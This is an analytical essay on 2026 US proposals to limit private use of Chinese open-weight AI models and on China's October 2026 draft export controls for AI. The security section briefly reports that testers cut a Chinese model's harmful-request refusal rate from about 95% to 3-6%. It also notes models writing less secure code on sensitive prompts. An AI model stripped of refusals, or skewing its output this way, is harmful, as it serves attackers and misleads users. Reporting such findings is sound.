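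Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, objected that trade policy was overshadowing "a critical national security tool". BIS told Reuters that it used the list and its other tools daily, but it did not explain the pause.

Kessler's fear was reasonable. On 22 June, six days after the Reuters story, China's commerce ministry put ten American companies on its export control list. Its spokesperson called this a response to the Pentagon's 8 June expansion of its list of Chinese military companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Since Beijing responded to those additions within two weeks, it might well respond to more than 100 Entity List entries at once.

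In November Commerce used the Entity List again, adding seven companies registered in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Commerce did not list any of the seven for developing AI models.

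Listing Moonshot would still not make it illegal to download K3, but it could affect K3 more than earlier open models because of K3's licence. Moonshot wants to earn money from American hosts, so the licence requires an American cloud company to negotiate with it to sell access to K3. If Moonshot were listed, the cloud company's lawyers might well advise it to offer something else. The licence therefore gives Washington a way to discourage American companies from hosting K3.

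### Procurement rules, warnings and liability

A procurement rule would use government contracts to require suppliers to keep Chinese models out of the products they sell to the government, or out of any tool they use for government work. A rule covering tools would reach much further. Senator Tom Cotton argued for restrictions in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 29 July. According to his office, major defence contractors write software for the Department of War with Cursor, whose coding agent is based on a Kimi model. A rule covering tools would apply to this work even if the finished software contained no Chinese model.

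Companies that serve both the government and private customers might then drop Chinese models everywhere, because keeping two sets of tools is expensive and they could lose a contract over one mistake. Procurement rules are therefore one of the few options that could change private behaviour on a large scale without a new law on private use. However, they would have little effect on start-ups with no federal customers.

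A security advisory is a public warning from a government agency, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), and has no legal force. It still influences the people who approve purchases, because an executive who ignores it will find a later breach harder to explain to customers, insurers and courts. In 2025, the NSA and the White House's cyber director considered issuing an advisory on Chinese AI laboratories, but administration officials blocked the plan. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models. Its main accusation concerned how the developers had built their models, not the risks the models might pose to customers.

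The proposed executive order on hosting would have been much harsher. American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. No host could honestly promise that a model has no backdoor. Large cloud companies might have accepted the risk and charged more for it, while smaller ones would probably have stopped offering the models. The order could also have reduced privacy for some customers, who might have moved from an American host to Moonshot's API, which sends their text to a Chinese company.

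Making hosts liable would affect K3 more than most models, because so few users can run it without a host. A small Qwen model that fits on one processor would be far less affected. The more capable and dangerous Chinese models tend to be larger, so host liability would at least affect the models that officials worry about most.

Of these proposals, only Commerce's draft supply-chain rules, which also failed in 2025, could have prohibited private companies from installing a Chinese model at all. They were also the most open to challenge in court, because the limits of Commerce's power over foreign technology are unsettled.

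### The disclosure plan

By November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters article published in The Jerusalem Post. The Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the idea. The three people who described it did not know whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

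Customers might avoid a company that admitted using Chinese AI, or the company might switch models to avoid having to admit it. Airbnb seems to have felt some of this pressure already. It told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a few Chinese ones, all through approved American providers. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the politicisation of trade and technology and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights, but made no specific threat.

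A notice on a website does not stop anyone from using Qwen, so the embassy had little to object to. This appealed to officials who wanted to avoid angering Beijing. It is hard to decide, however, which products need the notice. Anysphere trained its Composer 2 model from a Moonshot base and sold it under its own name. A rule that covered only unmodified Chinese models would miss Composer 2, but if the rule covered every product derived, even indirectly, from a Chinese model, many companies would not know whether they had to comply.

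Even if no customer read the notices, a disclosure rule would give the government a rough count of the companies that use Chinese models, something it now lacks.

### The House report of November 2026

Two days after the disclosure story, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a 50-page report called "Beijing's AI Playbook". It came from an investigation they had begun in April and extended to the food delivery company DoorDash in July. Their staff collected documents and briefings from the three companies and held classified briefings and closed discussions with agencies, AI developers and academics.

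The evidence from the companies is the most useful because outsiders can rarely see which models a company runs. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one.

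Anysphere's case is different because it did not tell customers that its product's base model was Chinese. This became public only when an independent developer identified the model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts it reviewed, that any of the three companies had broken the law.

The committees made five findings from this and other evidence. They concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of the use is hard to track, and that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committees also attributed much of China's progress to capabilities taken from American models. They described open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence, and said the "monetization phase has begun". Finally,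 they found that the risks grow as the models become more capable, partly because ordinary testing may miss differences in how they behave.

The first two findings are based on company records and are hard to dispute, but the claim about a deliberate strategy is weaker. In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee cites a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described cheap exports that bind users to Chinese technology. This evidence shows that people in the Chinese state see a strategic benefit, but not that Moonshot or Alibaba publish weights for that reason. A company that is behind its American rivals also has an ordinary commercial reason to give away a good model, because it can win users who would never have paid for it.

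The foreword also cites reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The chairmen treat this as a reason for Americans not to depend on those models, and therefore as an argument for restricting their use, though they do not present their proposals as retaliation. If Chinese officials in turn cite American restrictions as a reason to keep their models at home, each country's restrictions will help justify the other's without either government intending to respond to the other.

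The report's 12 recommendations come under five headings, beginning with "Build the American Alternative". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, the chairmen asked the Trump administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use those developers' products. The second heading, "Know What Is Running", includes a standard for tracing where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would have let Cursor's customers see that it used Kimi. The remaining headings cover sharing information about threats, penalties for distillation, and lasting rules coordinated with allies.

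The bans proposed in "Beijing's AI Playbook" would cover only federal systems and contract work, with a limited waiver process, and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report as otherwise cautioning companies against Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, could presumably keep using Qwen for customer service under these proposals.

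### How much Americans use Chinese models

Nobody knows what share of American AI use depends on Chinese models. Each available figure measures something narrower, though people often quote it as if it were the overall share.

Chinese models have handled more than 30% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since early February 2026, and by July their share had reached about 60%. In October the three most popular models among all OpenRouter users were Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare and switch between models, so they are more likely than others to seek a low price. The data also omit contracts made directly with model developers, and Airbnb's Qwen assistant if it runs through a different provider. Chinese models' share on OpenRouter could therefore be higher or lower than their share of the whole market, though large direct contracts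 with American laboratories suggest that it is higher.

The House report instead cites Chinese models' share of downloads, which was 41% over the previous year on the leading repository of open models. The figure covers downloads worldwide and doesn't measure how people used the models. One copy may answer 80,000 messages a day, while a student may delete another after an afternoon. The figure also leaves out closed American models, which nobody can download.

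Cotton's letter cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. This is the least reliable of the figures because it could include both start-ups that test Qwen on one minor feature and those whose whole product depends on it. It would also mean much less if it covered only start-ups that already use open-weight models.

The three companies' records are more trustworthy than any of these percentages, but the committees chose those companies because they were known or suspected to use Chinese models. Together, the figures are good evidence that Chinese models are common in American software, especially where cost matters more than a small improvement in quality, but they do not show that most American companies depend on these models.

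### Dependence and the Huawei precedent

Garbarino and Moolenaar base their case largely on Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that their products threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying them because they were affordable and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment. The chairmen see the same pattern in AI and want to act before Chinese models become as widespread as that equipment was.

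They also argue that AI could be worse than telecom equipment because it is harder to trace. A technician can find a radio on a tower, but a company can download a model, modify it, rename it and put it into another product, and years later nobody may remember where it came from. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly argues that widespread adoption of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage and builds the Party's ideology, along with security flaws, into foreign systems, even "when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

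DoorDash's evidence to the committees weakens the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A rural carrier had to buy new equipment and send people up towers to install it, whereas a company that changes models mostly has to adjust its software and test the results. Switching may also become cheaper if American open models improve.

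Composer 2 fits the comparison better. Anysphere made it by further training a Moonshot model, so under a ban Anysphere would have to find another base model and repeat much of that training. Companies that had adapted their systems to Composer 2 might have to adapt them again. How disruptive a ban would be therefore depends more on how many companies have built models or products on top of Chinese models than on how many use them.

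Huawei also had leverage that Moonshot lacks, because a telephone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier. K3's weights will keep working if Moonshot closes or Beijing forbids it to deal with Americans. K3's users depend on China for the next version, but they could switch to another model while the old one still worked. The exception is cloud hosts bound by the K3 licence, because Moonshot could presumably refuse to sign or renew agreements with them.

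Still, if American companies gradually stopped paying for domestic models, some developers might give up, and the alternative to Chinese models would be gone by the time anyone needed it. This risk is a stronger reason to support American open-weight models early than to ban Chinese ones. The Huawei case supports the same conclusion. The 2012 warning about Huawei failed partly because small carriers had no equally cheap alternative, so a warning about Chinese models might also fail without an affordable one.

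### Security

The security case for limiting private use cites dangers both to companies that use Chinese models and to everybody else. As a danger to users, the committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. That would matter a great deal to a defence contractor that uses Cursor. However, the finding covers only some models and prompts, and a company can check code with other tools before running it. The committees also acknowledged that hosting a model in the United States, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

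The dangers to everyone else are better documented. An American laboratory reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work released so far. Testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce its refusal rate on harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The foreword also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

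These are serious problems, but limits on American companies would do little to solve them. Restricting companies such as DoorDash would not have stopped the attacker in South Korea from downloading DeepSeek. A ban would, however, restrict law-abiding companies that might use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, as Hugging Face did when it investigated a break-in with Zhipu's GLM 5.2. The concern about criminals using powerful open-weight models also applies equally to American models of the same ability, which the committees want Washington to help build.

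A proposal published by Just Security would require all models, American and Chinese, to be tested for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and would make access to the American market depend on the results. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also proposes testing but would add restrictions aimed at Chinese models. Testing is better than a ban for addressing bad behaviour that evaluators can measure. But it would not find every backdoor or reduce dependence on Chinese models, and that dependence could grow faster if the models passed.

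### Cost, enforcement and American developers

Opponents of restrictions first point to price. An American company that had to replace K3 with Fable 5 would pay more than three times as much for each token of output. The House committee chairmen investigating DoorDash acknowledged in their letter to the company that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for companies and consumers. Global Times is run by the Chinese state, but it and the chairmen do not really disagree about costs.

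The chairmen reply that the low prices may not last. They write that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state funds and subsidised computing, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate. K3's price and licence are consistent with this account. But open weights limit how much Moonshot could raise its price, because companies could return to an older model with a freer licence, or a large user could run K3 on its own hardware.

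Tom's Hardware points out that a ban on downloaded weights would be hard to enforce. K3's size makes enforcement somewhat easier, because the model needs 64 linked processors and a regulator can ask the limited number of companies that own such clusters whether they use it. This method will become less effective as developers produce smaller versions, and it has never applied to the many small Chinese models. A rule could therefore stop most use of the largest models, but compliance for the others would depend on each company's honesty.

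A ban would help some American developers and hurt others. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from the loss of a cheaper competitor, as Sacks complained, while Anysphere would lose the base of its main model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the concerns, saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so he has an interest in as many models being used as possible. Sacks and Huang could still be right about competition despite their interests. If a ban took effect while American open-weight models were far behind, many businesses would have to choose between a more expensive closed model and a worse open one.

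A committee aide used similar language, telling CNBC that the committees were examining whether American companies had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The aide's reference to "restricted" models came less than a month after Commerce had cut off Fable 5.

### American open-weight models and the next Congress

American developers also publish open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines. But in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

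Amazon introduced Ergo on 1 December and pitched it as an American alternative to the Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo might be good enough for a company like Airbnb, which needs many cheap answers more than the best coding performance, but Anysphere competes on the quality of its code and would have more reason to stay with Kimi.

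A smaller laboratory would need the help that Garbarino and Moolenaar propose, though a company with Amazon's resources may not. Training a model is expensive, and a developer that gives away the weights struggles to recover the money. Federal computing time would lower the cost, and government purchases would provide some income. Congress had begun to move in this direction in September with a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

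Any bill that does not pass by early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships, and their successors will decide whether to continue the inquiry. Some Democrats are also suspicious of Chinese AI, as the bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act showed in 2025. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

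Limits on federal agencies and contractors have the best chance of becoming law, because Congress has already passed such rules for DeepSeek and TikTok and the House report wants to extend them to all Chinese models. A rule for private companies would face opposition from customers who save money by using Chinese models, advisers who defend open models, and officials who fear retaliation. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation of some kind has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and spoke warmly of China there, returning only hours before the House report came out.

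## China's draft export controls on large AI models, October 2026

China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on large AI models in October 2026. The draft was already public when the two House chairmen warned in November that Beijing might restrict overseas access to its best models, but they cited reports that Beijing had considered doing so.

Officials began preparing the draft controls in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with CCTV. That was before Moonshot released Kimi K3 and before DHS signed its order against DeepSeek, so neither event can have prompted the work. Research institutes, industry associations and leading AI companies assessed the plans in advance. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part said the drafters had kept adjusting some of the AI entries over several months to keep up with the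 industry. K3 could therefore have influenced details such as the size at which a model needs a licence.

The plans became public on 7 July, when Reuters reported that officials had spent the past month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. MOFCOM led the meetings, which covered limits on closed and open models, including unreleased ones (Nusca, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, 2026). Officials were also considering making the theft or leak of model technology an offence under the National Security Law and restricting funding for AI start-ups (RANE, *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Later in July, the Financial Times reported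 that MOFCOM was also consulting chip companies, on proposals that extended to training data and chip designs (TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, 2026).

The October draft covers all of these technologies but is milder than the strictest July options. It does not keep a model in China merely because it is capable, and it has no provisions on start-up funding or new offences. The Dacheng lawyers said the published version reflected many concerns companies had raised, which may explain the difference. But the July reports relied on anonymous sources, and officials may never have favoured the strictest options.

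### What the draft lists

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the export-control catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. Apart from a few pieces of solar equipment, the controls would cover know-how, not the products that companies make with it.

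The table below details the AI entries in the draft's annex. It combines Token Runner's account, Rong Zhihui's (2026) article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, and the ministry's own examples.

| Technology | Restricted (needs a licence) | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on "important data", or above one of three marks for compute, size or ranking | Trained on "core data" and offered as a service |
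| Agents | High-performance agents | The same agents, if meant only or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Cyber tools | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code |
| Chips | Advanced designs for AI processors, flash storage and memory | None |
| Computing clusters | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards | None |

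A developer would need a licence to export a large model that meets any one of three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The Biden administration used the same figure for training operations in its AI Diffusion Framework.

The entries on data apply to models of any size. Under Chinese law, "important data" is information whose leak could directly endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and "core data" is a narrower class that concerns national security and the lifelines of the economy. A small medical model could need a licence because of the health records in its training data. Enforcement would depend heavily on what developers disclose, because a model's training data is very hard to reconstruct from its weights.

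The agent entry contains the most numbers. A developer needs a licence if its agent technology passes any one of these tests:

- it breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps;
- it coordinates at least 60 agents at once, which take no more than twice as long as a single agent and agree at least 85% of the time;
- it works with at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds as often when it has to combine three or more.

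Rong thinks office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could qualify. The percentages are less objective than they look because they depend on the tasks a tester chooses. For example, an agent that reliably completes a 20-step holiday booking may fail at a 20-step software repair.

A separate test for agents covers systems that make fast decisions in changing conditions. To meet it, a system must control at least ten units with a delay of at most 200 milliseconds, beat 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks, and either plan 20 steps ahead or run ten agents at once. Rong associates this test with military technology. It could also cover the software behind game-playing systems from Tencent and NetEase, which she says have long surpassed 99% of top professionals at games such as StarCraft II.

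The chip thresholds are low enough to cover AI processors made with 14-nanometre technology, which leading manufacturers introduced more than a decade ago. In Rong's view, designs from Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT would need a licence, although the companies could still sell finished chips abroad. The cluster entry would affect a Chinese company that sold a customer in the Middle East or South-East Asia a complete 10,000-card data centre, or the source code of the software that manages one.

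The entries on cyber tools relate most closely to the fears that Anthropic's Mythos had raised in Beijing. 360's Tulongfeng looks for vulnerabilities, so it would probably need a licence. General-purpose models are harder to classify. According to RANE, GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, yet Zhipu sells it for all kinds of work. The ministry's explanation leaves unclear whether such a model counts as vulnerability-finding technology, or even as malicious-code technology if it can write an attack. The second classification would be much more serious, because malicious-code technology would be prohibited and no licence would be available.

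### What needs a licence

According to MOFCOM's official explanation, whether the controls apply depends on whether restricted technology moves out of China. A restricted model is therefore treated very differently depending on how it reaches a foreign customer.

| How the model reaches the customer | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
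| As a light version that runs on the customer's device | Outside the controls |
| As weights that the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| From the developer's own cloud or computing centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| As unpublished weights on the customer's own servers abroad | Full licence |
| Through a sale of the technology itself | Full licence |

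The ministry would also grant automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, for work on international standards, and for sending chip designs to foreign factories, which some Chinese chip designers depend on. A full licence involves the slower two-step procedure that ByteDance faced in 2020.

Suppose a bank in Riyadh wants to use ERNIE 5.0, a closed Baidu model that Rong lists among those with more than two trillion parameters, along with Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Baidu would need no licence to sell the bank API access. If Baidu ran the model on its own cloud in Saudi Arabia, it could get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers that risk "relatively controllable". If the bank wanted the weights on its own machines to keep customers' records in-house, Baidu would need a full licence. The bank could download Kimi K3 instead of waiting for Baidu to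 get that licence.

A Chinese developer would therefore find it easier to publish a model for everyone than to sell it privately to one foreign customer. This makes more sense as a concession to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose business abroad depends on open weights, than as a way to keep powerful models from the wrong users, who could also download a published model.

The categories can overlap, as with Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights in July, which seems to put them outside the controls. But large cloud companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access to the model, and the ministry's rules treat licensing Chinese technology for use abroad as an export. Publication may mean that the agreement needs no approval, but officials could also treat it as a new export. If they did, Beijing as well as Washington could discourage American cloud companies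 from hosting K3.

The ministry's explanation exempts companies that offer *restricted* models abroad through APIs. It does not mention models trained on core data, whose export the draft would prohibit, so a developer could not safely assume that it may sell foreigners API access to such a model.

### How much training reaches 10^26 operations

A standard estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

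C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the computer performs about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter afterwards.

Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so

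C = 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24.

That is about 1/34 of the compute threshold, and the model's parameter count is half the parameter threshold. K2 could have needed a licence under these rules only because of its ranking, unless Moonshot had trained it on important data.

By the same formula, Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would reach 10^26 operations only if Moonshot had trained it on about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as it used for K2. Training on twice as many tokens as K2 would take about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. However, K3 does not have to meet the compute test, because its 2.8 trillion parameters put it well above the size threshold.

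The formula leaves out some of the computing used to develop a model. Developers devote a growing share of their computing to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks after its initial training, and they run many experiments before the final training run. If officials counted all of this, more models would reach the threshold. A company and a regulator could therefore disagree in good faith, and by a large factor, about how much computing a model used.

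The thresholds for clusters and for models are roughly consistent. If each of 10,000 cards could perform 10^15 operations a second and used 40% of that capacity for training, the cluster would do 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and take about 290 days to reach 10^26. To train such a model in three months, a Chinese company would need more than 30,000 comparable cards, which are hard to buy under American chip controls. For now, the compute threshold probably applies to few Chinese models, if any.

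The size threshold is easier to check, at least for an open model, because anyone can count the parameters in the file. It is also easier to avoid, because a developer could leave out some of the experts in a model like K3 and stay just below two trillion parameters, perhaps with little loss of quality. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is already below the threshold. Rong still counts it among the models that the draft would restrict if DeepSeek had not published it, because she ranks it in the global top ten.

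### A ranking that foreign models can change

Unlike the other two tests, the top-ten test can change a model's status even when the model itself stays the same. Suppose a Chinese company has a closed model that ranks ninth in the world, with 1.5 trillion parameters and modest training compute. The company needs a full licence before it can deliver the weights to a foreign customer. Then OpenAI and Anthropic each release a better model, and the Chinese one drops to eleventh. As long as the model's training involved no important data, the company may now deliver the same weights without any licence.

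The draft test covers only models that are still near the frontier, so an American capability jump would loosen Chinese controls by leaving fewer Chinese models covered. Beijing could still rewrite the catalogue to guard its models more closely, which is the usual worry when one country's capabilities jump. A jump by a Chinese developer would bring the new model under the controls but may push an older Chinese model out of them.

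Unlike the ranking, which adjusts automatically, the compute and size thresholds are fixed. As models grow, ordinary ones will reach two trillion parameters, and a developer might then need a licence for a model that nobody considers advanced. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but that takes another revision.

A ranking is hard to apply because "mainstream public evaluations" could mean blind votes on Arena, a programming benchmark, or an index that combines many tests, and a model may rank sixth on one and twentieth on another. The result also depends on whether the list counts models or developers. If it counts models and OpenAI releases a large, a medium and a small version of its newest one, those versions could take three of the ten places and push several Chinese models off the list, so the test would no longer cover them.

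A new model also has no public ranking until outsiders have tried it. Moonshot offered K3 through its API eleven days before it published the weights, which gave evaluators time to test it. A developer that released the API and the weights on the same day would have to predict its model's ranking. A wrong guess might matter little for an open release, since the company could get an automatic licence as a precaution. It would matter more in a private sale, where a model could enter or leave the top ten between the start of negotiations and the delivery of the weights.

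### Registration before the rules are final

The licence requirements are only a proposal, but the ministries imposed an interim registration requirement on the day they published it. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register on a MOFCOM website before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad. The requirement covers sales of the technology, licences for its use abroad, changes of ownership that give a foreigner control, and other cases that the ministry specifies. The exporter must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. When it registers, it must name the recipient and the destination, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal.

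The draft controls also cover exports that companies have begun but not finished. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out this immediate effect but stressed that an export control is usually not a ban. Ting Peng, a partner at BZW Law Firm, thought the registration rules could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

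Registration does not require the ministry's approval. A company could apparently register and export even a technology that the final catalogue would prohibit, though other Chinese laws might prevent the export. The ministry said it wanted to understand the demand for these exports and guard against risks. Registration would also show officials which companies were hurrying to complete deals before the rules took effect.

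DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, used the system within a week. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that both had registered without difficulty, then released models as open source and licensed them abroad. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for some of its models, according to Token Runner.

Both cases support the ministry's claim that it does not want to stop open releases. They are weaker evidence of how quickly officials will grant automatic licences, because companies have so far only had to file information. DeepSeek and MiniMax are also prominent companies, and their smooth experience was useful publicity for the government. Developers have a reason to publish early, because weights released before the catalogue takes effect will already be public and nobody will need a licence for them.

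Public comments closed on 15 November. The announcement sets no date for the final version, and the Dacheng lawyers said companies' main concern was now whether officials would issue clearer operating instructions. An earlier revision took about six months. The ministries proposed controls on battery technology in January 2025 and adopted the revision in July (translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). At the same pace, the AI entries would become final around the end of April 2027. The 2020 revision took two years, so the interim registration could last much longer.

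### Misuse and routine revision

MOFCOM says the AI entries are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. This concern is credible because officials had worried about Mythos since the spring. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) connects that worry to the draft.

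Preventing misuse is an obvious reason to prohibit exports of malicious-code tools and of agents built for defence systems. It explains other entries much less well, because a criminal who wants help with an attack can still use an API, which the draft does not restrict, or download open weights, which need only an automatic licence. The top-ten test is also a poor measure of danger, since a model that can attack a power grid can still do so after better models push it to eleventh place.

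Xinhua reported that the ministry also called the revision routine and said it targeted no particular country, region or organisation. The procedure supports the first claim, because the ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and this time they consulted companies and gave the public a month to comment. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said China needs regular updates because it now exports technology as well as importing it. That is reasonable, but a routine revision can still make a major change. The US Commerce Department regularly updates its Entity List, which is still an important control.

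The draft's AI thresholds do not depend on the destination, but China could still treat some countries more favourably than others. The uniform thresholds support the claim that China has no target country, and Yuyuan Tantian contrasts them with the American AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into groups. However, MOFCOM promised extra help with exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. Officials who decide on a full licence will also know who the buyer is and where it is based, so they could refuse an American company and approve a Malaysian one under the same entry.

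### Protecting a lead and closing the Manus gap

Another explanation is that China wants to keep valuable technology from foreign competitors. CSET reads the battery entries added to the catalogue in 2025 as a sign that China was confident it led the world in those technologies. The 12 solar power entries among the 40 new ones fit the same pattern. So does the top-ten test, which restricts a model only while it is competitive.

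But China's position in AI is weaker. Its best models trailed the best American ones in most tests during 2026, and a 14-nanometre chip design would not help Nvidia. A better explanation for the chip entries, which Rong offers, is that they would stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese designs through joint ventures. China can have good reason to protect less advanced technology if its companies cannot get anything better.

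She also presents the Manus case as an important influence on the new controls. Officials had stepped in only after Manus had moved to Singapore and Meta had bought it. Since July, new State Council regulations on overseas investment have governed how Chinese companies move people and shares abroad. The catalogue would specify which technologies they need permission to take with them. The agent entry and the duty to register changes of control would both help officials if another start-up tried to follow Manus. This explanation fits the draft's details well and does not assume that any American measure prompted the controls.

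### Leverage over open models and over Washington

Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) gave a different explanation in July. Washington was working with American laboratories to control who could use dangerous models such as Mythos, and Trivium thought Beijing wanted a similar ability. On this view, the draft is meant less to stop exports now than to let officials stop them later.

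The automatic licence would give Chinese officials a way to keep a particular model in China. For now, a Chinese developer only has to register before it publishes the weights of a model that reaches one of the thresholds, but it will need a licence once the catalogue takes effect. Officials could then start to hold a model back by treating its application as an ordinary one rather than an automatic one. Even a short delay would hurt the company, because a model may lead the market for only a few weeks. In July, Gradient Flow said it no longer took future releases of Chinese open models for granted, though it did not expect them to disappear.

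Beijing would hurt its own developers by using this power. Chinese developers have won foreign users partly because open weights seem safe from any government's interference, as Zhipu advertised when Washington cut off Fable 5. One refused release would damage that reputation for all of them. American companies would lose little at first, since they could keep using the Chinese models they already had, but they would have to look elsewhere for new ones.

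Some Chinese commentators see the draft as leverage. Rong writes that a legal control list gives China bargaining chips and a bottom line in international negotiations over AI. Yuyuan Tantian expects the rules to give China a greater say in the global contest over technology. Both commentaries discuss power more openly than the ministry's statements do, but neither shows what the officials who wrote the draft intended.

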